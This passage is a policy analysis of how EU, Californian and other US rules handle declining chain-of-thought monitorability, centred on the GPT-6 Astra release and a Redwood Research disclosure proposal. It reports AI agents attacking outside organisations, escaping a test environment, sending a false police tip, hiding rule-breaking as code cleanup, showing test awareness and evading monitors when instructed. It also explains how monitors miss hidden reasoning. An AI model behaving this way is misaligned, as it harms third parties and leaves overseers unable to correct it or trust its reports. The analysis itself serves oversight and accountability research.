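The code requires signatories to report a serious incident within a set time of learning that their model was involved. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A fall in monitorability doesn't count as a serious incident, so it would only come up after one, when the provider has to explain the cause and any failure of its safeguards.

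Even for security incidents, the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe one must be before a provider has to report it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes an incident, known as RubyGems, that OpenAI had discussed with the AI Office but not formally reported. A regulator still working out that threshold seems unlikely to treat a worse test score as an incident.

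A fall in monitorability has a better chance of counting as a material change. Signatories must update a Model Report when they have reason to believe that their original case for the model's safety no longer holds. If that case relied on reading the chain of thought, evidence that monitors were missing more problems would be such a reason. If a provider deliberately changes a released model, for example by training it further to write shorter reasoning, and the change undermines the safety case, the provider must finish updating the report before offering the new version. Signatories also send an updated report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace it.

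### Enforcement in Europe

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order corrective measures, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

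Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines for providers of general-purpose AI models that intentionally or negligently commit any of the violations it lists, which include giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The word "incomplete" means that a provider can be fined for an omission. But this ground appears alongside the one for failing to answer a formal request, so it most naturally covers answers to the AI Office's questions. Signatories file Model Reports without being asked. If a report didn't mention that the model's reasoning had become harder to read, the AI Office would probably have to show that the provider had breached the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, since the code is voluntary. It would be easier to send the provider a direct question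 and fine it for an evasive answer.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions. This account comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links these requests to incidents in which the two companies' agents hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

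Virkkunen did not mention chain-of-thought monitorability, and legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. The AI Office may also have too few staff to read the technical detail in every Model Report closely. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

### California

California's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one.

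The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. The company could satisfy this requirement with a general account of its monitoring. It doesn't have to list the training choices that might weaken that monitoring, or say which of them it has made.

The transparency report has to give basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a system card containing this information is enough. The report doesn't have to cover architecture, rewards or training methods, and developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish.

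A fall in monitorability could still belong in the report if it changed the risk assessment. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The types of incident it lists include a model evading the control of its developer or user. If a company considers this unlikely because its monitors would detect it, a less effective monitor directly affects that conclusion. A company that considers the model incapable of causing such harm has much less reason to mention monitoring.

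California's definition of a critical safety incident includes one case that concerns monitoring, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes as a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A model whose architecture makes its reasoning harder to read hasn't deceived anyone, so the loss of readability wouldn't count as an incident. It might, however, make real deception harder to detect, which would leave the company with fewer incidents to report.

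Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). A US authority may first learn from them that a company is using an unreleased model that is hard to monitor. But the company reports its conclusions about risk and could leave out the model's design.

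SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer would not normally make a false statement by saying nothing about recurrent depth, but it would by saying that "our monitoring remains as effective as before" if tests showed otherwise and the difference mattered to catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the legislature added this exemption late in the process, when it also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

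The requirement to follow a published framework may be the most useful part of the law for monitorability. If a developer wrote into its framework that it would report any substantial fall in monitorability, California could penalise it for failing to do so. The requirement doesn't cover OpenAI's promise to publish monitorability scores, because OpenAI made that promise in a blog post.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

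New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes duties much like California's for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Publishing a framework doesn't involve describing how a particular model was trained, and a drop in a test score wouldn't naturally belong in an incident report.

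Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so. An auditor checking whether a company's monitoring works as described might have to ask what had changed in the model. That would be useful, but it depends on how auditors interpret their job.

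Federal law adds no duty of this kind. The accord that President Trump signed with AI companies in September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later and could cover monitorability.

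Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator, but none had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. The draft SAFE AI Act would probably do the most to reveal training choices, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which would give officials a chance to ask about its design. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

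### One model under every regime

Suppose a large American developer that has signed the EU code builds its next model with recurrent depth because it gives better results for the same money. The company's monitor now misses twice as many cases of cheating as before. Its researchers suspect the architecture is the cause, but they haven't trained the comparison model that would show whether they're right. The company starts using the model internally in November 2026 and releases it in Europe and the United States in February 2027.

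While the model is only in internal use, California should receive a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use. The AI Office might learn something about the design earlier, because a Model Report has to describe, at a high level, how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. If the company files or updates a report on its previous model that autumn, it may have to mention its plans for recurrent depth.

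On release, the duties diverge.

| Law or code | Recurrent depth | Fall in monitorability | Who would be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | Yes, with the reasons for it | Relevant test results | AI Office or national authorities, on request |
| EU code, Model Report | Yes, at a high level; in detail on request | Yes, if material | AI Office; possibly a public summary |
| California SB 53 | No | Only if it affects the catastrophic-risk assessment | The public |
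| New York RAISE Act | No evident duty | Probably not | No one, unless an incident follows |
| Illinois SB 315 | No evident duty | Possibly, through audits from 2028 | Auditors |

The company could comply with all of these without publishing anything about recurrent depth. It might also publish nothing about the monitor, if it could show that its assessment of catastrophic risk rested on other safeguards.

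Suppose the company's system card attributes the fall to "normal variation between training runs". If its researchers had good evidence that the architecture caused the fall, that explanation could be a misleading statement under California law, as long as it was material to catastrophic risk. If they only suspected this, the company would have a fair chance of relying on the good-faith exemption. Reporting the fall without explaining it would be safer still.

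The company would lose that option if the AI Office formally asked what might have caused the fall. An answer that discussed variation between training runs but left out the new architecture would be incomplete, even if every sentence in it were true. With an annual turnover of €20 billion, the company could be fined up to €600 million for that answer. For a misleading system card, California could fine it at most $1 million per violation.

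## GPT-6 Astra: a published decline and an unpublished design

Something close to this imaginary case happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company published a long, often unflattering account of how much less a monitor could learn from Astra's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It published very little about how it had built the model. Journalists reported that Astra used recurrent depth, but OpenAI did not confirm this in the system card.

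### The report and the alarm

The first public account of the design was The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which appeared shortly before the launch. The Information reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible, and compared it to a looped design that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, posted the following day by a researcher who had reviewed earlier work on such designs, explained that a looped model passes no more hidden information from one token to the next than an ordinary transformer does. It can do more unwritten work on each token but cannot carry an endless unwritten train of thought through a whole task.

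Looped transformers are commercially appealing because they could reduce computing costs. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, cites studies in which they matched standard transformers while using 50% to 90% less computing power.

The news followed a July incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Outside investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped with the investigation, said that losing the transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation", Gizmodo reported. Tech Brew quotes his warning that the new technique could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's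 few red lines. OpenAI had also just announced that it would release Astra with additional chain-of-thought monitoring, so it seemed odd that it might have chosen a design that made such monitoring less useful.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, doubted that the alarm was justified. He pointed out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress visible reasoning. It adds hidden computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do, and the model may then need to write less, but making the model bigger would have the same effect.

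Several of the experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set. They expected other companies to copy the technique and push it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning.

### Pachocki's reply

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours. He wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said this was "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". As Constantin noted, Pachocki had co-written the 2025 joint paper that asked developers to report on monitorability. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, its first two authors, made similar statements.

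Depth here means something close to opaque serial depth, and looping adds to it as extra layers do. A model that runs its 32 layers twice is as deep as one that runs 64 layers once, and there is no obvious reason why the looped model's reasoning should be harder to monitor.

Pachocki's statement ruled out the worst possibility, a model that does hundreds of loops between words, but was otherwise vague. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders learned only how Astra's depth compared with an unknown number. The comparison also gives little information about how much depth changed from one model to the next. If GPT-5.6 Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice as much as GPT-4, Astra would be four times as deep as its predecessor and the statement would still be true. That probably didn't happen, but nothing OpenAI had published ruled it out.

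Pachocki also said that OpenAI would share more details of the architecture later. Kahn's article treats recurrent depth as an established fact, but Constantin reported two days later that OpenAI had not confirmed it.

### What OpenAI disclosed about monitorability

OpenAI published the system card with the model on September 3. In its main tests, Astra performs a task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as the monitor and answers a question about what Astra did. Depending on the test, the question is whether a hint influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether its output has some property, such as exploiting a flaw in a coding test. OpenAI ran each test with a monitor that saw only the reasoning, one that saw only the actions and outputs, and one that saw everything. It scored the monitors with g-mean², which rewards both catching bad cases and clearing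 innocent ones.

The monitor given only the reasoning and the monitor given everything both did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI uses the second kind in practice. The monitor given only actions did better on Astra.

OpenAI found that most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence that the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, much of the gap disappeared. Comparing equal lengths is a sensible way to look for the cause, but a deployed monitor has to work with whatever the model writes. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains of thought are much shorter than its predecessor's, and Astra scored lower on almost every test.

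Two tests still showed a decline at longer lengths. In one, which uses health questions where the patient offers an opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical justification. In a third test, with coding tasks that the model can only pass by breaking a rule, Astra remained harder to monitor when its reasoning was short. It tended to describe the workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more explicit about getting round the rule. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate.

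The better results from actions alone are only partly good news. The gain on two tests reflects a real improvement in openness, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint it had used. OpenAI traced much of the remaining gain to quirks of the tests, including cases where the monitor misjudged GPT-5.6 Sol. Actions also cannot settle some of the most important questions. If a model does badly on a safety test, for example, its actions look much the same whether it couldn't do the task or chose not to.

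### Control over the reasoning, and doing without it

The second measure is controllability. OpenAI gives the model an ordinary exam question with an instruction about its reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase, and checks whether the model complies. A model that can't follow such instructions probably can't make its reasoning look better to a monitor either, so a low score is good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented earlier models' low scores as reassuring.

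Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI compares texts of similar length because long ones are harder to control, so a model that writes less would otherwise seem better at controlling its reasoning than it is. In one example, the models had to solve a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters, without mentioning that they were doing so. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning debating whether to obey, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote mostly symbols instead of words. Astra followed the instruction, and all three models got the right answer.

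OpenAI also found that Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. This growth worries researchers more than the score does, because developers plan to do more reinforcement learning.

The third measure is no-CoT capability. UK AISI, which tested Astra before release, gave it mathematics competition problems to solve without writing any reasoning. It reported the result as a time horizon, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. The horizon was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, nearly nine times as long.

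UK AISI warned that this figure might be too high because of contamination (some of the problems or their solutions may have been in the training data). A model that remembers an answer doesn't need to work it out. The institute also had little time, did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. But OpenAI reports that its own tests also showed a large increase in what Astra could do without reasoning text, so contamination is unlikely to explain the whole result. Outsiders can't easily check this, since OpenAI has no plans to offer the model with its reasoning switched off.

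UK AISI also observed that people can generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but that it is more compressed than before and contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear. The summaries that users get instead of the raw text were often missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyberattacks. An outside organisation that relied on those summaries to oversee the model would have had much less to read than OpenAI did.

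OpenAI also tested Astra under instructions to evade its monitors and found that it sometimes could, mainly on tasks that needed little written reasoning.

All this is much more than the United States required any developer to publish, and most of it makes the product look worse. Readers can also use it to check the results against one another in several ways.

### What OpenAI left out

The card's section on data and training has three short paragraphs. The first describes diverse datasets and the filtering of personal information. The second explains in general terms that OpenAI's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The third explains why scores for older models may differ from those published earlier. The section could describe almost any reasoning model OpenAI has released. It doesn't mention recurrent depth, the number of layers, or the rough comparison with GPT-4 that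 Pachocki had just given on social media.

OpenAI commented on causes in two sentences of the monitorability section. It was "fairly confident" that there were no significant direct pressures from grading the chain of thought, and "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain the rise in controllability. It published no evidence for either claim in the card.

Both sentences are narrower than they look. The first does not rule out direct pressure that OpenAI considers insignificant, or indirect pressure, such as rewards for a safe-looking answer that also affect the reasoning. The second covers only controllability. OpenAI did not make the same claim in the card about the shorter reasoning or no-CoT capability, although Korbak wrote elsewhere that OpenAI did not believe architecture had caused the drop in monitorability.

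The omission matters because OpenAI found that controllability rose along with no-CoT capability, and extra depth is one of the things that could increase that capability. Readers would therefore want to know whether OpenAI compared Astra with a similar model without the architectural changes or reached its conclusion some other way. OpenAI may well have had good grounds for its confidence, but the card doesn't include them.

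OpenAI had handled a similar problem better a few months earlier, when it published its evidence that accidental grading had done little harm to GPT-5.4 Thinking. The review by Redwood Research gave outsiders reason to believe most of it. With Astra, OpenAI stated its level of confidence without giving the argument for it, and wrote that it was still investigating why controllability had risen.

### Why OpenAI released the model

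OpenAI went ahead mainly because it considered Astra better aligned than its predecessor. It regards a model's underlying alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an extra layer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on launch day, adds that the worrying findings came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools, which it said takes a significant amount of computing power.

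The best evidence for the claim about alignment is a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to its models. Researchers replayed each task up to the last step, let each model continue, and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times.

That is a large improvement on realistic tasks. But a monitor counted the flags, and OpenAI had found that a monitor with full access generally catches less with Astra. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. I don't expect this to explain the whole difference, because the flagged behaviour is mostly actions, which became easier to monitor.

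Astra also showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the cases where either model had produced text that mentioned a possible test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. This is a reasonable check, but it can only remove cases where test awareness appears in writing, and Astra writes less.

The outside testers were more cautious. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested Astra for three days. It found low rates of misbehaviour, but Astra showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not treat those rates as substantial evidence either way. In simulated hacking exercises, UK AISI saw Astra attack targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when it was not told whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 runs when it was explicitly told that the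 internet was off limits.

OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not say what the limit was or which of its many scores it would apply to. The pledge also may not protect the chain of thought, because OpenAI says it could maintain monitorability by other means, such as reading a model's internal activity. It promised to explain its approach in the coming months, but until it does, nobody outside the company can tell whether a future model has exceeded the limit.

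### After the release

Three days after the launch, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, its "primary bet" for checking whether alignment works, was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. The third cause is better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It makes models smarter even when they write no reasoning.

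The first cause on this list is partly about training, though the list doesn't include architecture. If a developer rewards or penalises what a model writes to a colleague, and the model's private notes are mixed with those messages, the notes may change too. Pachocki acknowledged that this blurs a boundary OpenAI has tried to preserve, which is more informative than anything in the card's section on training. He also expected doubts about monitoring to increasingly slow AI progress overall, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

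On September 9, OpenAI amended the card. It added a warning to the alignment section that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider the results together with the limits of monitoring. It also revised a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, to stress that OpenAI was counting only the metagaming that Astra put into words. Both changes improved the card by connecting the good results in one part to the bad results in another. Later that month, OpenAI corrected some health scores and added appendices on related products. No September entry in the change log concerns the sections on training or monitorability.

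In a letter the same day, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI what it had done to assess whether technical changes to Astra, including "recurrent depth", would affect oversight and record-keeping. The card did not contain an answer, and without The Information's report the senator might not have known to ask.

Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 10. According to TMTPost's *美国参议员致信OpenAI*, a Chinese news brief, he cited the fall in monitorability that OpenAI had reported. He asked the company to explain publicly what risk standard it had used to approve the release, and to give technical information to three federal agencies responsible for standards, intelligence and cybersecurity. He requested a reply by September 17. He also wrote that OpenAI should stop offering its models to the public if it could not show that they were sufficiently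 monitorable.

A developer that sees this exchange might conclude that candour invites criticism. Van Hollen could cite the decline only because OpenAI had published it, and a company that had run fewer tests or withheld the results would have been harder to criticise. This is a drawback of voluntary disclosure, though OpenAI would presumably have faced harsher criticism if the results had leaked along with the architecture.

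The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control, and may have broken California's SB 53. Forlini (2026) reported the allegation on September 14 in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The allegation is separate from the dispute over architecture but related to it, because an assessment of loss of control would normally have to consider how well people can monitor the model.

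### How critics changed their minds

Pachocki's sentence about depth reassured some of the most alarmed researchers before the system card came out. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad if true, but he called the clarification great news because the increase in unwritten computation seemed minor. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but urged him to lead work on an industry standard because other companies might go further.

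*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also describes becoming less worried, and guesses that Astra used three or four loops. Published research offered some further reassurance. Although one small model had run up to 64 loops, the largest looped model in the literature used only two, so more loops may not be worthwhile at scale.

Greenblatt also welcomed the figure but thought it didn't answer the main questions. He first asked whether OpenAI could later increase the number of loops. A developer can train a looped model to work at several depths and release it at a low setting. The statement about depth would then apply only to that setting, not to the greater depths the model could use. He also asked whether the architecture would make it natural to use far more depth in future models, and whether Astra showed an unusual jump in what it could do without written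 reasoning.

OpenAI answered the last of these questions in the card, and the answer was not reassuring. The no-CoT time horizon increased ninefold, which is an unusual jump unless contamination explains most of it. The researchers who relaxed when they heard about the depth had not seen this result, which was the most relevant one.

Earlier research had already given some reason to think that a factor of two could matter. The analysis cites experiments in which multiplying a model's number of layers by 1.3 doubled its no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six. The author warns that those experiments had several confounding factors and that loops probably help less than new layers do. Still, a difference "within a factor of two" may not be small.

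The episode gives a rough idea of the harm late disclosure can do. For several hours, people who follow this subject closely believed that OpenAI might have abandoned readable reasoning altogether. Even afterwards, Kahn told readers that the only text a looped transformer produces is its final answer. That isn't true of Astra, and OpenAI prints examples of its chain of thought in the card. If rival developers had also believed that OpenAI might have abandoned readable reasoning, they would have had less reason to hold back themselves, which was what Pachocki feared. OpenAI removed much of the misunderstanding by publishing one approximate ratio, which revealed very little about the design and could have been published before the story broke.

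Earlier disclosure would not have satisfied everyone. It would not have reassured people who feared the precedent, and some at OpenAI thought that reporting the technique at all did harm by spreading it. OpenAI would also have found it hard to disclose only the ratio. To answer Greenblatt's question about turning up the loops, it would have to say whether the model has any.

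## The view that developers should publish the choices themselves

OpenAI published Astra's scores but not its design, so outsiders learned that monitors were catching less but had to guess why. Some researchers think a developer in that position should also tell the public, at least in outline, about any new architecture or training method that could leave overseers less of a model's reasoning to read, preferably before it commits most of its computing power to the change.

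The most detailed version of this view is Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which came out a week after the Astra card.

### What a score leaves out

A monitor might score 0.80 on a developer's old model and 0.65 on its new one. An outsider with only those two numbers can't tell what caused the drop, and the right response depends on the cause. If the developer penalised long reasoning, it could ease the penalty and might recover much of the loss. If it graded the chain of thought, even 0.65 might be too high, because the model could have learned to leave out things that the test didn't cover. If the new model uses recurrent depth, the next one might have more loops and score lower still. Or the developer might simply have switched to a weaker monitor.

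Pachocki denies that architecture was responsible for Astra's decline in monitorability, but Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear and think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. OpenAI has published nothing that settles the question, and the answer affects what developers can do about the problem. If the decline comes mainly from better pretraining, every developer will run into it, even those that don't use loops. If architecture contributed much, developers could keep a good deal of monitorability by agreeing not to use certain designs.

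The problem extends beyond one model. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. The Frontier Model Forum had already warned that developers' future choices could easily destroy chain-of-thought monitoring. Somebody has to compare developers' training choices with the test scores to find out whether this is now happening.

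Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show what outsiders can learn when they know a model's design. Sheffield and colleagues found that two of them, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had far more opaque serial depth per layer than standard transformers. They traced Kimi-K3's result to an architectural change that they consider somewhat concerning. They attributed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result to a flaw in their measure, which was counting long chains of very light computation. Both models had unusually high measurements, and the researchers needed the designs to tell that only one result was a cause for concern.

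### Before the model exists

A developer can test monitorability only once it has a model. By then it has spent the money, its staff are waiting to use the model, and a rival may be about to release something better. A commenter in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion, writes, "It is hard to win a fight when the model is trained". (Neuralese is a nickname for latent reasoning.) The commenter would prefer a promise to achieve sufficient monitorability to no promise, but sees a stronger case for a promise not to train models with latent reasoning while frontier developers are competing as they are now.

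This applies much more to architecture than to the other training choices. A developer that regrets a length penalty can go back to an earlier saved version and repeat the last stage of training, but one that regrets its architecture will usually have to train a new model from the beginning. Architecture could also cause the largest losses. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post introducing a policy paper, treats designs without a chain of thought as the most concerning route, because researchers still find a model's internal states very hard to interpret.

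In "The case for reasoning transparency", an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind describe the chain of thought as a window for watching for scheming and deception, and say that we must strive to keep it open. Google researchers started the institute, but its essays do not represent Google's official view. Shah also co-wrote the paper that formalised opaque serial depth, the measure that Redwood Research wants companies to report.

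If readable reasoning is the default, it seems fair to put the burden of proof on a developer that wants to depart from it. But nobody can enforce that burden without knowing about the departure. The developer would at least have to announce the change early enough for others to dispute the justification.

### What Redwood Research proposes

Redwood Research first asks companies for regular, externally verified information about how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. The public version should let outside scientists judge whether a model could do much more complex reasoning than before without writing it down. Once an outside evaluator had checked the figures, a company could report the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across its models, including the deepest one in real use and those its staff use most, without publishing the designs themselves.

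Redwood suggests that developers give a model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth. If Pachocki had compared Astra with an open-weight model instead of GPT-4, readers could have calculated Astra's depth.

A depth figure alone would miss some important changes. Companies often run many copies of a model together, and the copies could pass each other internal numerical states instead of written messages. Monitors would then have no messages to read, even though the depth figure might barely change. Redwood therefore wants companies to disclose whether their models communicate this way and whether they store shared memories in a form that nobody can read. Sheffield and colleagues add that a company should say if it trains an ordinary model on the outputs of a much deeper one, since the ordinary model might inherit some of the deeper one's problems.

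A company could also report no-CoT capability, alongside or instead of depth. Redwood suggests calculating the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, with and without written reasoning. Suppose the two scores tended to rise by the same amount in past models. A new training method that added 5 points to the score with reasoning and 12 to the score without it would have disproportionately improved the model's ability to work without written reasoning. This measure covers training methods as well as architectures, and the company could report it without describing the method.

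The next request is that companies publish how monitorable they think their models are, how they think this varies with architecture and training method, and what evidence they have. Companies would disclose grading and length penalties mostly here, because depth doesn't reflect them. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments, and publish their findings without trade secrets. Under this arrangement, OpenAI would have had to show outside experts the evidence behind its assurances about Astra.

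Redwood also wants each company to publish a policy on architectures that could allow more latent reasoning. The company would explain which designs it considers risky, how it would recognise one, and what evidence would persuade it that such a design did not reduce monitorability. It would also explain how it plans to trade off performance against monitorability, and publish any later changes to the policy. This comes close to putting the burden of proof on the company, because a design that met its own criteria for risk would be treated as risky until tests showed otherwise.

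The weakness of Redwood's proposal is that the company sets both the criteria and the standard of evidence. A company could do everything Redwood asks by announcing that it would accept any loss of monitorability for a 5% gain in performance. Critics could at least quote that policy, whereas now they have to infer a company's attitude from what it releases.

### Why internal models, and why six months

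The reporting would cover general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including models the company never released. Redwood proposes this mainly because it wants people to understand how architecture affects monitorability in general. Released models are a poor sample for that because they differ from each other in dozens of ways, whereas a looped prototype and its conventional counterpart at the same company may differ in little else. Redwood also wants public understanding to keep up with research on new designs, and points out that a company can abandon a poorly monitorable architecture more easily at an early stage.

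With the six-month lag, the rule covers prototypes that were promising enough for a company to scale up but are not yet the best available. If the threshold were today's best public model, the rule would not cover a looped prototype slightly behind that model until the prototype caught up, when the company might be weeks from releasing it.

Even so, the reports would come later than the argument for early disclosure requires. A company could establish in small experiments that looping works, commit to it, and have nothing to report until it had trained its first large looped model, so outsiders would hear of the decision only after it was made, though still before the release. Redwood partly makes up for this by asking companies to disclose how much they are investing in such architectures, for example the rough share of their research computing and the number of researchers involved. A report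 that a company had moved a fifth of its research computing to looped models would warn outsiders much earlier than any depth figure could. Redwood mentions this request only briefly, but it is probably the most useful part of the proposal for anyone who wants to contest a choice in time.

Redwood offers six months as an example of how often companies might share evidence, without giving a separate reason for that interval. It fits the capability threshold fairly well, because a model that matches the best public one on any given day will still be above the threshold when the next report is due, so that report will cover it. Signatories to the EU code already update the reports on their most capable models about every six months, which should reduce the extra work.

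But in the six months between reports, a company could adopt a new architecture, train a model with it and put the model on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in early March 2026, then GPT-5.6 Sol, and then Astra on September 3. Redwood suggests that a significant jump in depth might call for a fresh assessment outside the regular schedule. For contesting a choice, that trigger matters more than the schedule, and it would be better as a firm requirement.

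### Accountability after an incident

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not make it impossible to scrutinise. It begins with the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. Other OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May, but this became public only much later, when independent researchers discovered it. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini got out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

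After events like these, somebody has to work out what happened and who is responsible. An agent might break into a server because a user told it to, because it believed it was in a simulation, or because it was pursuing a goal that nobody had given it. The server logs could look the same in every case, but different people would be responsible. The agent's reasoning is often the best evidence of why it acted, as the Hugging Face investigators found. A developer that chooses a less readable design will have less of this evidence to hand over, and may benefit from that, since people who sue for damages normally have to prove their case.

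That is a good reason not to let developers make the choice without disclosing it. Publishing the choice would also record when the developer knew about the problem. A company that announced in March that a new design would weaken monitoring would struggle to claim in October that nobody had foreseen it. Company lawyers may advise against publishing for that reason.

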